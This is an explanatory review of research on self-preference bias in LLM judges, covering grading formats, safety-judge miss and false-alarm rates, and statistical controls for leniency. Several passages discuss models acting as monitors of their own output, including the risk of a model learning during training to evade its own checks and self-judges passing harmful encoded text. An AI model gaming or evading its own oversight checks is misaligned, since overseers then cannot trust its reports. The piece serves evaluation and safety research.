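# Self-preference and leniency when language models grade their own outputs

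## How language models grade answers, and why a model might be asked to check its own

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can grade text as well as write it. Given a question, an answer and marking instructions, a model returns a score or a verdict, usually with reasons. Researchers call a model in this role an LLM judge, or simply a judge, and they call the model that wrote the answer the generator. Judges became common because having people mark thousands of long answers is slow and expensive. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) defines the method as using a capable model to evaluate the outputs of other models or its own. The judge and the generator can therefore be the same model, and many studies report that judges favour their own work, a tendency known as self-preference.

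### Three ways to ask for a verdict

Suppose a landlord asks for a two-sentence notice, without commas, telling tenants that the water will be off on Tuesday from nine to noon. Answer A reads: "The water will be off on Tuesday from nine to noon. Please fill a jug beforehand." Answer B reads: "Dear tenants, the water will be off on Tuesday. We apologise for the trouble." A judge can grade these answers in three formats.

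| Format | What the judge sees | A plausible verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparison | Both answers | A is better |
| Direct assessment | Answer B and a scale from 1 to 10 | 5 |
| Rubric-based evaluation | Answer B and a list of yes-or-no criteria | Two sentences: yes. No commas: no. Names the day: yes. Gives the hours: no. |

In a pairwise comparison, the order of the answers can affect the verdict, so Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, ran every comparison twice with the order swapped and recorded a tie when the two runs picked different winners. Numeric scores are hard to calibrate, since one judge's 7 may be another's 5. Rubrics avoid both problems, but somebody has to write the criteria and decide how to combine the results. For some measurements, Pombal and colleagues use the fraction of criteria satisfied,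 which would give answer B half marks. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) requires an answer to meet every criterion, so B would fail. HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 medical chats with more than 48,000 criteria, gives each criterion a weight that the judge never sees. Some of its criteria describe faults, so a "yes" on those lowers the generator's score.

The choice of grading format matters a good deal. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) took 30 legal tasks and produced model-written answers at three deliberate levels of quality. Practising attorneys graded the answers both by rubric and by comparison. The comparisons recovered the intended order far better, with an average rank correlation of 0.908 against 0.150 for rubric scores, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. Model judges showed the same pattern. The study covers one profession and a small set of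 tasks, so it doesn't settle which format is best in general, but it shows that two studies of the same judge can disagree because they used different formats.

### Judging whether a text is safe

A quality judge estimates how good an answer is, while a safety judge decides whether it breaks a policy, a written set of rules about what a model may produce. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* describes a safety judge that takes in a developer's own policy along with the content, reasons about both and returns a decision, so developers can change the rules without retraining it.

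Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges the Judges?*, built a Chinese benchmark called C-SafeQA that labels the safety of the answer rather than the question. A clean refusal of an alarming request counts as safe, while a harmful reply to a mild-looking question counts as unsafe. Under their policy, a model that faithfully translates or encodes harmful content has still produced harmful content. In one case, a user asks for a translation of a French sentence that calls smoking one of life's pleasures and dismisses talk of its dangers as scaremongering. The model translates it accurately and adds no warning. The reference label, the verdict the researchers treat as correct, is "unsafe". One of the safety judges they tested gave the same verdict, but another marked the reply safe, as many people would.

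Borderline cases like this are common. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) labels replies on five levels, from explicit refusal to full compliance, and counts the top three as harmful. The lowest of those three is partial compliance, where a reply gives some relevant information but with heavy caveats or missing steps. The labellers rated willingness to comply rather than accuracy, so malicious code that would never run could still count as harmful. *Omni-SafetyBench* (2025) compared a panel of five models with human annotators and examined 39 cases where they disagreed about harm. Borderline severity accounted for 61.5% of these cases, cultural context for 25.6%, and plain errors by the models for 12.8%. According to *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), judges do better on explicit material such as violence than on bad advice in regulated fields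 such as finance.

Two numbers describe how a safety judge errs. The miss rate is the share of harmful texts that the judge marks as safe, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless texts that it marks as harmful. Many papers call these the false negative and false positive rates, or report recall, which is one minus the miss rate. In safety work a miss is usually the worse mistake, because harmful text reaches somebody or a dangerous model passes its test, while a false alarm blocks a good answer or wastes a reviewer's time. But the miss rate means little without the false alarm rate, because a judge that marked every text as harmful would have a miss rate of zero.

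C-SafeQA shows the trade-off between missing harmful answers and raising false alarms on harmless ones. One judge in the study, Qwen3Guard, has a middle label for unclear cases. On answers to questions that the researchers had disguised in various ways, it missed 54.6% of harmful answers and raised false alarms on 6.8% of harmless ones when the middle label counted as safe. With the same judge and answers, counting the middle label as unsafe reduced the misses to 39.8% and increased the false alarms to 14.9%.

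A judge's miss rate also varies with the answers it grades. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, tested four safety judges on 100 answers, half of them harmful by the majority vote of three people. One judge, WildGuard, missed one of the 50 harmful answers, but it missed 77% on the disguised Chinese-language questions in C-SafeQA. Even a change in style can raise the miss rate. When Eiras and colleagues had a model rewrite the 100 answers as stories, a human annotator's labels stayed the same, but the HarmBench benchmark's judge went from 6 misses to 18.

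### Where a model meets its own output

Benchmarks are the most familiar setting. People tend to prefer the strongest models as judges, and these are also the models they most want to rank, so a model can easily end up grading its own answers.

Developers also use language models as judges in training. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, receives a reward for each and shifts towards those that earned more. A conventional program can check a sum or run a test on code, but it can't judge whether an essay is good, so developers use a language model for that. The Chinese company DeepSeek has gone furthest in having the same model produce and judge answers. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes using the model's own votes as feedback on open-ended questions. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the model being trained also scores its own answers against rubrics on tasks that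 are hard to verify, and training improves its answering and its judging together. DeepSeek reports that the scoring is robust and needs little human annotation. Pombal and colleagues describe the risk of a feedback loop in which a model gets better at satisfying its own preferences without improving at the task.

Programmers submit code changes to a shared project as "pull requests", which somebody reviews before the project accepts them. AI agents now do both the submitting and the reviewing. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, searched public records from January 2024 to April 2026 and found 248,641 agent-written pull requests with at least one AI review. The product that wrote the code also reviewed it in 208,145 of them, a different product reviewed it in 45,269, and some had both kinds of review. These figures count products, and a product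 can run on more than one underlying model.

OpenAI's Codex tool uses the same underlying model to write and review code, according to *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025). The reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests that Codex had written entirely by itself. Of those comments, 46% led to a code change, compared with 53% of comments on human-written code. The team takes this as a sign that the reviewer remains about as effective on its own model's code. The evidence is partial, because it doesn't measure how many bugs the reviewer missed. OpenAI also tuned the reviewer to raise fewer false alarms, even if it missed more bugs, reasoning that developers bypass a noisy tool. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) describes a similar practice, in which a team of agents reviews nearly every pull request at the company.

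The last setting, and the one closest to safety, is a check on a draft answer before the user sees it. NVIDIA's *LLM Self-Check*, a documentation page for its NeMo Guardrails toolkit, describes a simple version. The toolkit asks a model whether the draft is illegal, unethical or harmful to any person, and blocks the draft if the model answers "yes". The main model checks its own draft unless the developer names another model. The simplest sample prompt gives the model only the draft, so it judges without seeing the conversation that produced the text or being told that the text is its own. If the checking model runs out of tokens and returns nothing, the toolkit blocks the draft, which risks a false alarm but avoids a possible miss. NVIDIA presents the prompts as starting points and recommends a purpose-built safety model where the main model doesn't follow them reliably.

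### The case for and against self-inspection

A model can write a harmful answer in a cipher or another encoding, so that it looks like noise or innocent text until someone decodes it. A filter that searches for dangerous words will find none, and a small classifier trained on ordinary prose may do no better. Even labeling such output is hard. Of the 465 answers in C-SafeQA that ended up labeled "disputed" rather than safe or unsafe, 365 came from the two kinds of question that involve encoding.

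The generator is an obvious candidate to inspect its own output, since a model that can write in a code can probably read it. It may still fail, because writing and reading are different skills, and in a fresh context the model may lack the hint that told it which code to use. But it has an advantage over the usual filter in that it can be much larger. Llama Guard 4, one of the safety judges that Yang and colleagues tested on C-SafeQA, has 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), while one of the generators had 397 billion. The inspector also keeps pace with the generator without extra work, because they are the same model.

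Checking may also take less computation than writing. Trębacz and colleagues point out that finding a correct code change can require a broad search, while refuting a bad one takes a few targeted tests. Their reviewer caught a large share of known serious bugs using a small fraction of the writer's computation. When they reduced the computation available, however, performance fell faster on model-written code than on human-written code. The test set also included only bugs that people had already confirmed.

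One objection to having a model check its own work is that it may be too lenient. This can happen through self-preference, but it can also happen without favouritism. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, so a model that has nonetheless written something harmful may have failed to recognise the harm, and it can fail again when it checks the text. This is a shared error, in which the judge and generator make the same mistake because they have the same beliefs. A filter is useful when the generator has already made a mistake, and those are the cases where asking the same model again is least reassuring. During training, a model might also learn to write in ways that evade its own checks, a possibility Trębacz and colleagues say they watch for.

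An equally capable model from another developer could serve as an independent judge, with the same reading ability but no part in writing the text. This costs more to arrange, and a company may not want to send private drafts to a competitor. The judge can also make the same errors as the generator if the two learned from similar data.

### Three reasons for a wrong "safe"

A model that writes a harmful encoded answer, inspects it and marks it safe might do so for any of three reasons. It may be unable to read the encoded text, in which case it should catch the same answer in plain language, and the remedy is a judge that can decode. It may be able to read the text but be lenient toward every author, in which case it would also pass an equally harmful answer from any other model, and a stricter policy or a lower threshold for "unsafe" would help. Or it may be lenient only toward itself, in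 which case it would have caught the same harm in another author's answer. A different judge is the natural remedy only in this last case, where the fault lies in the pairing of judge and author.

All three produce the same verdict, and judges can differ greatly in overall strictness. *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026) had two judges, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, label 3,534 answers to clinical questions as safe or as unsafely overconfident. They agreed on 67% of the answers. GPT-5.4-nano alone marked 1,147 answers unsafe, and Claude Sonnet 5 alone marked 15. The gap also depended on which model had written the answer. The judges' unsafe rates differed by 54 percentage points for Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and by about 5 for xAI's Grok 4.3. Neither judge was made by Google or xAI, so a judge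 can grade two models very differently even when neither is itself.

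## How to tell self-preference from good judgment and from general leniency

The simplest measure of self-preference is the raw self-win rate. Researchers show a judge its own answer next to another model's on many questions and count how often it picks its own.

self-win rate = times the judge picks its own answer ÷ all comparisons that include its own answer

A model can pick its own answers well over half the time without favouring them, because its answers may be better. If a model writes the better answer 80% of the time, a perfect judge would pick that model's answers 80% of the time, even if the judge were the model itself.

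In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) separated cases where a model rightly preferred its own answer from cases where it wrongly did so. They used questions with checkable answers and kept only the comparisons in which exactly one answer was correct.

legitimate share = self-wins with a correct answer ÷ all self-wins

harmful propensity = self-wins with a wrong answer ÷ all comparisons in which the judge's own answer was wrong

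The harmful propensity is how often a judge picks its own answer when the reference label marks that answer as worse. It can be high even when most of the judge's self-preference is legitimate. Suppose a model's answer is better in 90 of 100 comparisons and worse in the other 10, and the model picks its own answer in all of the 90 and in 8 of the 10. Then 92% of its choices for itself are legitimate, but its harmful propensity is 80%. Chen and colleagues found roughly this pattern in the largest models they tested.

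Essays and advice have no answer key, so researchers have to estimate how often the judge's own answer deserved to win. In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) write the probability that a judge picks its own answer as σ(δ + b), where δ is the true gap in quality between the two answers, b is the judge's bias towards itself, and σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. A neutral judge would pick that answer with probability σ(δ), so they measure self-preference as the average difference between the two probabilities.

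DBG score = average of [σ(δ + b) − σ(δ)] = the judge's self-win rate − a neutral panel's win rate for the same answers

One of their judges, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, gave its own answers a win rate of 52.3% against a rival's. The panel gave them 54.5%, so the judge rated itself slightly too low. Because of the S-shape, the same bias looks much smaller when the opponent is weak, which matters when comparing studies. A bias of b = 0.5 raises a self-win rate of 50% to 62%, but it raises one of 95% only to 97%.

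### Unearned credit and a control for it

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, break a similar difference into parts. The self-preference score, SP, is the average probability that the judge votes for its own answer. Its true win rate, Acc, is the share of questions on which the reference label prefers its answer. Recognised merit is the average probability of a self-vote on questions where the judge's answer is better, and unearned credit is the same average where its answer is worse. Splitting the questions into those two groups gives the first line below, and subtracting Acc from both sides gives the second.

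SP = Acc × recognised merit + (1 − Acc) × unearned credit

bias = SP − Acc = (1 − Acc) × unearned credit − Acc × (1 − recognised merit)

For example, if a judge's own answers deserve to win 60% of the time, and it has recognised merit of 0.9 and unearned credit of 0.35, its bias is 0.4 × 0.35 − 0.6 × 0.1, or 8 percentage points. Because the second term is subtracted from the first, a judge can have zero bias while often preferring its own bad answers, if it also overlooks enough of its good ones.

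Unearned credit may come from guessing rather than self-preference. A judge that tosses a coin on every question has no preference for anyone, but its unearned credit and recognised merit are both 0.5. The formula gives it a bias of +20 points if it deserves to win 30% of the time, and −20 points if it deserves to win 70% of the time. This matters because unearned credit comes from questions the judge got wrong, and a model that can't solve a problem may not be able to recognise the right solution either.

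Roytburg and colleagues control for guessing by replacing the judge's losing answer with another model's losing answer to the same question. The winning answer stays the same.

excess = average of [probability of voting for its own losing answer − probability of voting for the other model's losing answer]

The coin-tossing judge now scores zero. When several other models also lost on a question, the researchers average over them. They use a paired t-test to check whether the excess is larger than chance would produce. When they applied this method to four earlier experiments, most of the measured self-preference disappeared.

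The two losing answers are "equally inferior" only in that both lost to the same opponent, so one might be nearly right and the other nonsense. Roytburg and colleagues checked for this in several ways. The judges' overall win rates closely tracked those of the substitute models (a correlation of 0.85), and the results held, with more noise, when the researchers used only substitutes that had given the same wrong answer or had similar overall ability. The matching is less reliable on open-ended tasks, where an answer can be worse by any amount.

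*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) instead starts with pairs of answers of about equal quality. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer from 0 to 10, and two answers counted as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 of each other. The researchers measured how often a judge picked its own answer from such a pair in both presentation orders. To correct for judges that are swayed by order, they subtracted a baseline: how often the judge picked a pre-chosen answer in both orders when neither answer was its own. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct consistently picked its own answer in only 0.7% of pairs, but its baseline was also 0.7%, so the low rate isn't evidence of a bias against its own answers.

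This method has two weaknesses. The two scoring models differed by 0.54 points on average when they scored the same answer, more than twice the largest gap the method treated as equal. The baseline also can't fully remove a judge's general preference for a trait, such as length, if the judge's own answers have more of it.

### Why a ratio can explode

When a judge checks criteria one at a time, there may be no rival answer to prefer, so Pombal and colleagues measure false passes. They take the criteria that an output fails and calculate the share that the judge marks as satisfied. They then compare this share for the judge's own outputs with the share for outputs from unrelated models.

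overestimation ratio = false-pass rate on the judge's own outputs ÷ average false-pass rate on unrelated models' outputs

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference, however lenient the judge is. The figures below come from their experiment on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark where each criterion is a test that the code passes or fails.

| Judge | False passes, own code | False passes, unrelated models' code | Difference | Ratio |
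|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.0% | 1.9% | +36.1 points | 20.15 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 19.9% | 3.3% | +16.6 points | 5.97 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.8% | 57.9% | +19.9 points | 1.34 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 6.3% | 7.6% | −1.3 points | 0.83 |

GPT-oss-120B has a ratio more than four times that of Llama 4 Maverick, but a smaller difference in percentage points. Its ratio is large because it rarely passes other models' failing code, so the denominator is small. If GPT-5 had wrongly passed 3.8% of other models' failures instead of 1.9%, its ratio would have halved, even though it would still have been a very accurate judge of their code. A very lenient judge can't have a high ratio. On IFEval, a benchmark of checkable writing instructions, Gemma 3 4B passed 95.8% of unrelated models' failures. Even if it had passed all of its own, its ratio would have been only 1.04.

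The ratio also doesn't measure the number of errors. GPT-5's code failed only 337 of the 5,685 tests, and GPT-5 wrongly graded 128 of those as passes, about 2% of all the tests. That would inflate its benchmark score modestly, but it could still change a close ranking.

A strong model's few failures may also be unusually hard to spot, which would raise its ratio without any favouritism. Pombal and colleagues grouped the outputs by how accurately their twelve judges had graded them. GPT-5's ratio was between 7 and 15 in three of the four main groups and zero in the easiest. When they looked only at tests that both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had failed, GPT-5 was still 5.5 times as likely to pass its own code, but with only 209 such tests the 95% confidence interval ran from 3.1 to 12.8. So difficulty explains part of the ratio of 20, though apparently not all of it.

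### Removing severity and quality together

A judge may score its own answers higher than other models' answers because its own are better. Comparing its scores for its own answers with another judge's scores for the same answers controls for quality, but one judge may be more lenient than the other in general. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) puts these factors in one equation, where P(j, g) is the average score that judge j gives generator g.

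P(j, g) = μ + a(j) + b(g) + γ(j, g)

Here μ is the overall average, a(j) is the judge's general leniency, b(g) is the generator's quality, and γ(j, g) is the effect specific to that pairing. Self-preference is part of γ(j, g). Isolating it for judge A requires another generator B and an independent judge C.

difference of differences = [P(A, A) − P(A, B)] − [P(C, A) − P(C, B)]

Judge A's leniency cancels within the first bracket, and judge C's cancels within the second. The quality difference between the generators appears in both brackets, so it also cancels, leaving only the γ terms.

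Awuni and colleagues found that two judges favored their own model families equally, although the raw scores made only one of them look biased. The judges compared answers from four model families but never saw their own answers, so the study measures same-family bias. In each comparison a judge had one point to award or split, so no judge could be lenient to everyone. The Qwen judge gave Qwen answers 0.160 more than it gave the other families on average, while the Yi judge gave Yi answers 0.004 less. The other judges also rated Qwen highly and Yi poorly. Compared with those judges' scores for the same answers, the Qwen and Yi judges each gave their own family an extra 0.076.

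*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) similarly compares each judge's ranking of its own medical answers with other judges' rankings of them. Without physicians' verdicts, however, it can't rule out that a judge was right to rank its own answer higher than the other judges did.

A mixed-effects model does this sort of subtraction for many judges and generators at once. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), ten models each chose 20 story ingredients from a list of 200, and did this 30 times. Each model then scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7, without being told which model had made each one.

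score = β0 + βS × self + judge term + generator term + selection term + error

The variable "self" is 1 when a judge scores its own selection and 0 otherwise, so βS is the average bonus judges give their own selections. The model is "mixed" because it estimates βS as a fixed number but treats the judge, generator and selection terms as random draws around an average. Kimi K2.6 scored its own selections 1.09 points above everyone else's, but nearly every other judge rated Kimi's selections highly too, and the generator term accounts for that.

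The estimate of βS was 0.18 with all ten judges and practically zero without two that gave almost everything the same scores. An additive model can go wrong with such judges because it assumes that every judge marks a weak generator down by the same amount. If a judge that gives everyone about 5.5 is itself a weak generator, it doesn't mark its own outputs down, and the missing penalty looks like self-preference.

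*Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) deals with this by allowing some judges' scores to respond more strongly than others' to quality, as measured by human raters.

judge's score = severity + slope × human score + self bonus + family bonus + error

Their full equation also adjusts for which aspect of quality the judge is scoring. In their illustration, with severity set to zero, a slope of 0.8 and a self bonus of 0.25, an answer that people rate at 0.5 gets 0.65 if the judge wrote it and 0.40 if an unrelated model did. The method assumes that the judge and the human raters otherwise share preferences. If the judge writes long answers and favors them, but people don't favor them, the estimated self bonus will include the judge's preference for length.

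Even a perfect subtraction leaves differences specific to each pairing of judge and generator, and some of these have nothing to do with authorship. In the clinical study described earlier, the gap between two judges varied widely even across generators related to neither of them. Identifying self-preference therefore requires knowing how large such differences usually are. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) estimates this with a permutation test. After subtracting the human raters' view of each answer and the average view of judges from outside the family, it reassigns judges to generators at random 20,000 times. None of the three families it tested showed a bonus distinguishable from those under random assignment.

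### The same measures applied to harm

For safety judgments, a miss rate can replace the score. Suppose judge A and an independent judge C both check harmful texts written by A and by another model, B.

| | Harmful texts by A | Harmful texts by B |
|---|---|---|
| Missed by judge A | 30% | 20% |
| Missed by judge C | 15% | 10% |

A's miss rate is 30% for its own texts and 20% for B's, while C's is 15% for A's texts and 10% for B's. In percentage points, A's excess for its own texts is (30 − 20) − (15 − 10) = 5. As a ratio, there is no excess, because 30 ÷ 20 and 15 ÷ 10 are both 1.5. Mixed-effects models for yes-or-no verdicts usually work with odds, which give a third answer. A's odds of a miss are 1.71 times as high for its own texts as for B's, compared with 1.59 times for C, an excess of about 8%.

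All three calculations are correct, but they rest on different assumptions about ordinary leniency. Judge A misses twice as many harmful texts from each author as C does. If leniency multiplies miss rates, A is twice as lenient as C to everyone, and A's harmful texts are harder to catch whoever checks them. If leniency adds the same number of points to each rate, A is lenient to everyone and slightly more lenient to itself.

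The number of harmful texts that get through doesn't depend on the choice of scale. Out of 1,000 harmful texts by A, judge A passes 300 and judge C passes 150, so replacing A with C would stop 150 more. The same replacement would stop 100 more of B's texts. Most of the benefit would therefore come from using a stricter judge, and a stricter threshold for A might achieve much of it.

A study of harm should therefore report all four miss rates and the number of texts behind each, and it should choose its scale before seeing the results. It should also report the false alarm rates on both authors' harmless texts. Such a study needs a large sample. With 200 texts behind each miss rate, the 5-point excess would have a standard error of about 5.4 points if the four rates were independent, and 1,000 texts behind each would only reduce that to about 2.4. Having both judges grade the same texts should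 lower the standard error, because the judges will tend to find the same texts hard.

The harmful texts from A and B also need to be matched, because A's are the ones its refusal training failed to prevent, and they may be subtler than B's. Following Roytburg and colleagues, one could compare A's verdict on its own harmful answer with its verdict on a similarly severe answer from B to the same request.

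### Who decides what is harmful?

Few questions about harm have an answer that a program can check. People or other models can judge instead, but both often disagree among themselves. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), which tests models acting as mental-health counsellors, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judged the same replies and agreed on whether a reply was harmful in 41% to 62% of cases, depending on which model had written it. If either judge's verdicts were the reference, the other would appear wrong on 38% to 59% of replies.

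Human labels are the natural standard, but they are noisy too. In the quality ratings that Spiliopoulou and colleagues collected, all three raters agreed 81% of the time. Corrected for chance, their agreement was only 0.28, where 1 is perfect, partly because most answers received high marks. Harm labels can be just as skewed when most texts are safe.

A panel of models may match people on average while differing from them on individual cases. In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen and colleagues found that their panel gave one model a win rate of 66% and people gave it 63%, but the panel and the people agreed on only 74% of the individual comparisons. That level of agreement may be good enough for estimating a difference between win rates, but it is worse for measuring unearned credit or a miss rate, which depend on identifying which answers are bad.

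Wrong labels can make a perfect judge look lenient towards itself. Suppose a panel wrongly labels 5% of harmless texts as harmful, and that 100 of model A's 1,000 texts are harmful, compared with 500 of model B's 1,000. The panel's "harmful" pile then contains 45 harmless texts by A and 25 by B. A perfect judge marks these as safe, so it appears to miss 31% of A's harmful texts and 5% of B's. If A is the judge, this looks like strong self-preference. It is useful to include an independent judge because an equally accurate one would show the same gap.

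Including the judge or a related model in the panel introduces a different bias. Pombal and colleagues had no answer key for the medical benchmark HealthBench, so they used a majority vote of five models, one from each family they were testing. When the other four split evenly, the fifth model's vote becomes the reference label, so that model is correct by definition. Self-preference can have the most effect in these disputed cases. When they rebuilt the panel without the judge's family, GPT-oss-120B's overestimation ratio rose from 1.00 to 1.26 and GPT-5's from 1.54 to 1.67, while most other judges' ratios barely changed.

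Excluding the judge from the models that provide the reference labels is not always enough, because related models may also favour it. Yang and colleagues, who built the equal-quality pairs, meant to keep the scoring models' families out of the test, but one scoring model was Google's Gemini and two of the tested judges were Google's Gemma models. Roytburg and colleagues had GPT-5 label the news summaries on which they tested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo. With their control in place, both judges favoured their own losing summaries less than other models' losing summaries, by 18 to 23 percentage points. If GPT-5 is lenient towards related models, it would have labelled only their very poor summaries as losing, and some of that gap would come from the labels.

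Excluding every related model has two drawbacks: the excluded model may be one of the best judges available, and each judge is then held to a slightly different standard. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, involves a related trade-off because it also grades the three models on its judging panel. Giving them equal votes should limit any one model's favouritism, but this matched human labels slightly less well than weighted votes did (0.50 against 0.55, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

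A panel of unrelated models can still share the judge's errors. Pombal and colleagues looked at criteria that every generator had failed. The right verdict on these is always "fail", so any agreement beyond chance must come from shared mistakes. Their judges agreed beyond chance on instructions for both programming and writing. If models also share mistakes about harm, a panel will label some harmful texts as safe, and a judge that passes those texts will appear correct.

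## Tests on tasks with a known or agreed right answer

Maths problems, multiple-choice questions and programming tasks let researchers check a judge's verdict without relying on anyone's opinion. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen and colleagues used 500 maths problems, 1,000 questions from the general-knowledge test MMLU, and the programming tasks in the MBPP+ benchmark. The judges were eleven models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Each judge compared its own answers with those of the same seven opponents, which ranged from the small Llama-3.2-1B to GPT-4o. The prompts didn't say which model wrote each answer, every pair appeared in both orders, and the judge could declare a tie.

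### Deserved and undeserved votes

The better a model was at a task, the more often it picked its own answers. The correlation between accuracy and self-win rate was 0.80 for maths, 0.82 for knowledge and 0.77 for code. The strongest models were mostly right to prefer their own answers. When exactly one of the two answers was correct and Qwen2.5-72B picked its own, its answer was the correct one 97% of the time in maths, 84% in knowledge and 85% in code. For the much weaker Llama-3.2-3B, the figures were 52%, 33% and 53%.

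These shares depend heavily on the opponent. On knowledge questions, 93% of Qwen2.5-72B's votes for itself were right against Llama-3.2-1B, but only 45% were right against GPT-4o. A strong judge that is mostly compared with weaker models will look fair because its votes for itself are usually right. Using a judge to rank close rivals is more like the GPT-4o case.

The next table gives the harmful propensity, which is how often a judge picked its own answer when only the opponent's was correct.

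| Judge | Maths | Knowledge | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 32.7% | 30.1% | 44.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 34.3% | 73.4% | 44.1% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 63.6% | 46.9% | 39.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 57.5% | 53.7% | 46.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 86.2% | 73.5% | 62.7% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that stronger models make fewer mistakes but are more likely to stand by the ones they make. The trend is clear on maths and knowledge tasks but weaker on code.

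The highest figure in the table, 86.2% for Qwen2.5-72B, is less reliable than it looks because it is an unweighted average over seven opponents. The rate was 100% against five of the weaker ones, but they would seldom have solved a problem that Qwen2.5-72B got wrong, so those rates probably rest on few cases. The rate was 53% against GPT-4o and 50% against Mistral-Small.

The paper also appears to treat ties inconsistently. In maths, Qwen2.5-3B picked its own answer over GPT-4o's in 1.2% of comparisons, or 6 out of 500. Yet its harmful propensity against GPT-4o was 36.3%. Six votes could produce that rate only if GPT-4o had beaten it on about 17 problems. The 36.3% probably comes from verdicts with the tie option removed. If so, it is misleading to compare a judge's harmful propensity with its overall self-win rate, as the paper does with 86% and 55% for Qwen2.5-72B.

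All of these verdicts were single letters, given without any reasoning. Chen and colleagues also had five of the judges reason step by step before deciding, and then tried versions of the same five models that DeepSeek had trained to reason at length. The harmful propensity fell each time. These are averages over the five judges:

| Reasoning before the verdict | Maths | Knowledge | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
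| None | 50% | 66% | 52% |
| Short | 29% | 54% | 32% |
| Long | 22% | 49% | 11% |

The last row involves different models judging different answers, because the retrained models also wrote their own answers. A judge that works through a problem is also more likely to find the right answer, which would reduce its mistakes about every model's answers. A fall in harmful propensity therefore doesn't show that the judge has become less biased toward its own answers.

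### Grading one criterion at a time

Pombal and colleagues had twelve models from the Gemma 3, Llama 4, Qwen 3, GPT and Claude 4.5 families check answers one criterion at a time. Each judge also served as a generator. An overestimation ratio (described earlier) above 1 suggests self-preference, and a ratio below 1 means the judge was stricter with its own failures. The table shows how many judges had a 95% confidence interval that lay above 1, included 1 or lay below 1.

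| Benchmark | Range of ratios | Above 1 | Unclear | Below 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (writing instructions) | 0.98 to 1.47 | 2 | 10 | 0 |
| LiveCodeBench (code) | 0.83 to 20.15 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| HealthBench (medical chats) | 0.71 to 1.54 | 6 | 2 | 4 |

A judge could favour itself on one benchmark and not on another. Llama 4 Maverick had a ratio of 1.34 on code and 0.71 on medical chats, while Claude Haiku 4.5 had 1.71 and 0.90. On IFEval, eleven of the twelve ratios were above 1, but the samples were too small to confirm most of them. GPT-5 had the highest ratio there, 1.47 (confidence interval 0.48 to 2.53), because it wrongly passed 7 of the 32 instructions it had failed.

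GPT-5's ratio of about 20 on LiveCodeBench is by far the largest, partly because its failures were hard to spot. Pombal and colleagues found that 65% of GPT-5's failed tests were on programs that the twelve judges graded with less than 70% accuracy on average. For Gemma 3 4B, a much weaker coding model, the figure was 19%.

The results for OpenAI's other model, GPT-oss-120B, also suggest that authorship isn't the whole explanation. It passed its own failing code at 6 times the rate for failing code from unrelated models, but it passed GPT-5's at 9 times that rate. GPT-5 passed GPT-oss-120B's failing code at 12 times its rate for unrelated models. Authorship can't explain why GPT-oss-120B was lenient towards programs that GPT-5 wrote. The two models may make similar mistakes or share a style that both associate with correct code.

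Self-preference also depended on the grading format. On IFEval, nine of the judges also scored whole answers and compared answers in pairs. Self-preference was much stronger in the pairwise comparisons than in the other two formats, where it was about equal. Judging answers one at a time may therefore reduce the bias, but it doesn't remove it.

### Medical answers and criteria that describe faults

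On HealthBench, Pombal and colleagues compared each judge's scores with those from their five-model panel. They subtracted each judge's average leniency to show which generators it overrated or underrated. On a 100-point scale, Gemma 3 4B gave itself 10.9 points too many and GPT-5 gave itself 4.6 too many. Seven of the twelve judges overrated themselves and five underrated themselves, most by less than 3 points.

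The largest of these shifts, for Gemma 3 4B, would change its ranking. The panel's scores placed it tenth of the twelve generators, but it would have been fifth, almost level with GPT-5, if it had been the only judge. Self-preference accounts for only part of that rise, because Gemma 3 4B also overrated its two larger relatives and marked GPT-5 down by 12.5 points. GPT-5's bonus to itself would not have changed its own position, because it already led by 8 points. Some of that bonus may reflect quality that the panel missed, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 also rated GPT-5 1.9 points higher than the panel did.

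The HealthBench criteria that describe faults, such as giving inaccurate information, resemble safety checks, because a judge that overlooks a fault makes the same kind of error as one that marks a harmful text as safe. Pombal and colleagues fitted a regression to about 212,000 verdicts to see which kinds of criteria increased self-preference. Fault criteria increased it slightly, raising the odds of a judge overrating its own answer by an extra 8%. A judge that would otherwise overlook 10% of the faults in its own answers would then overlook 10.7%.

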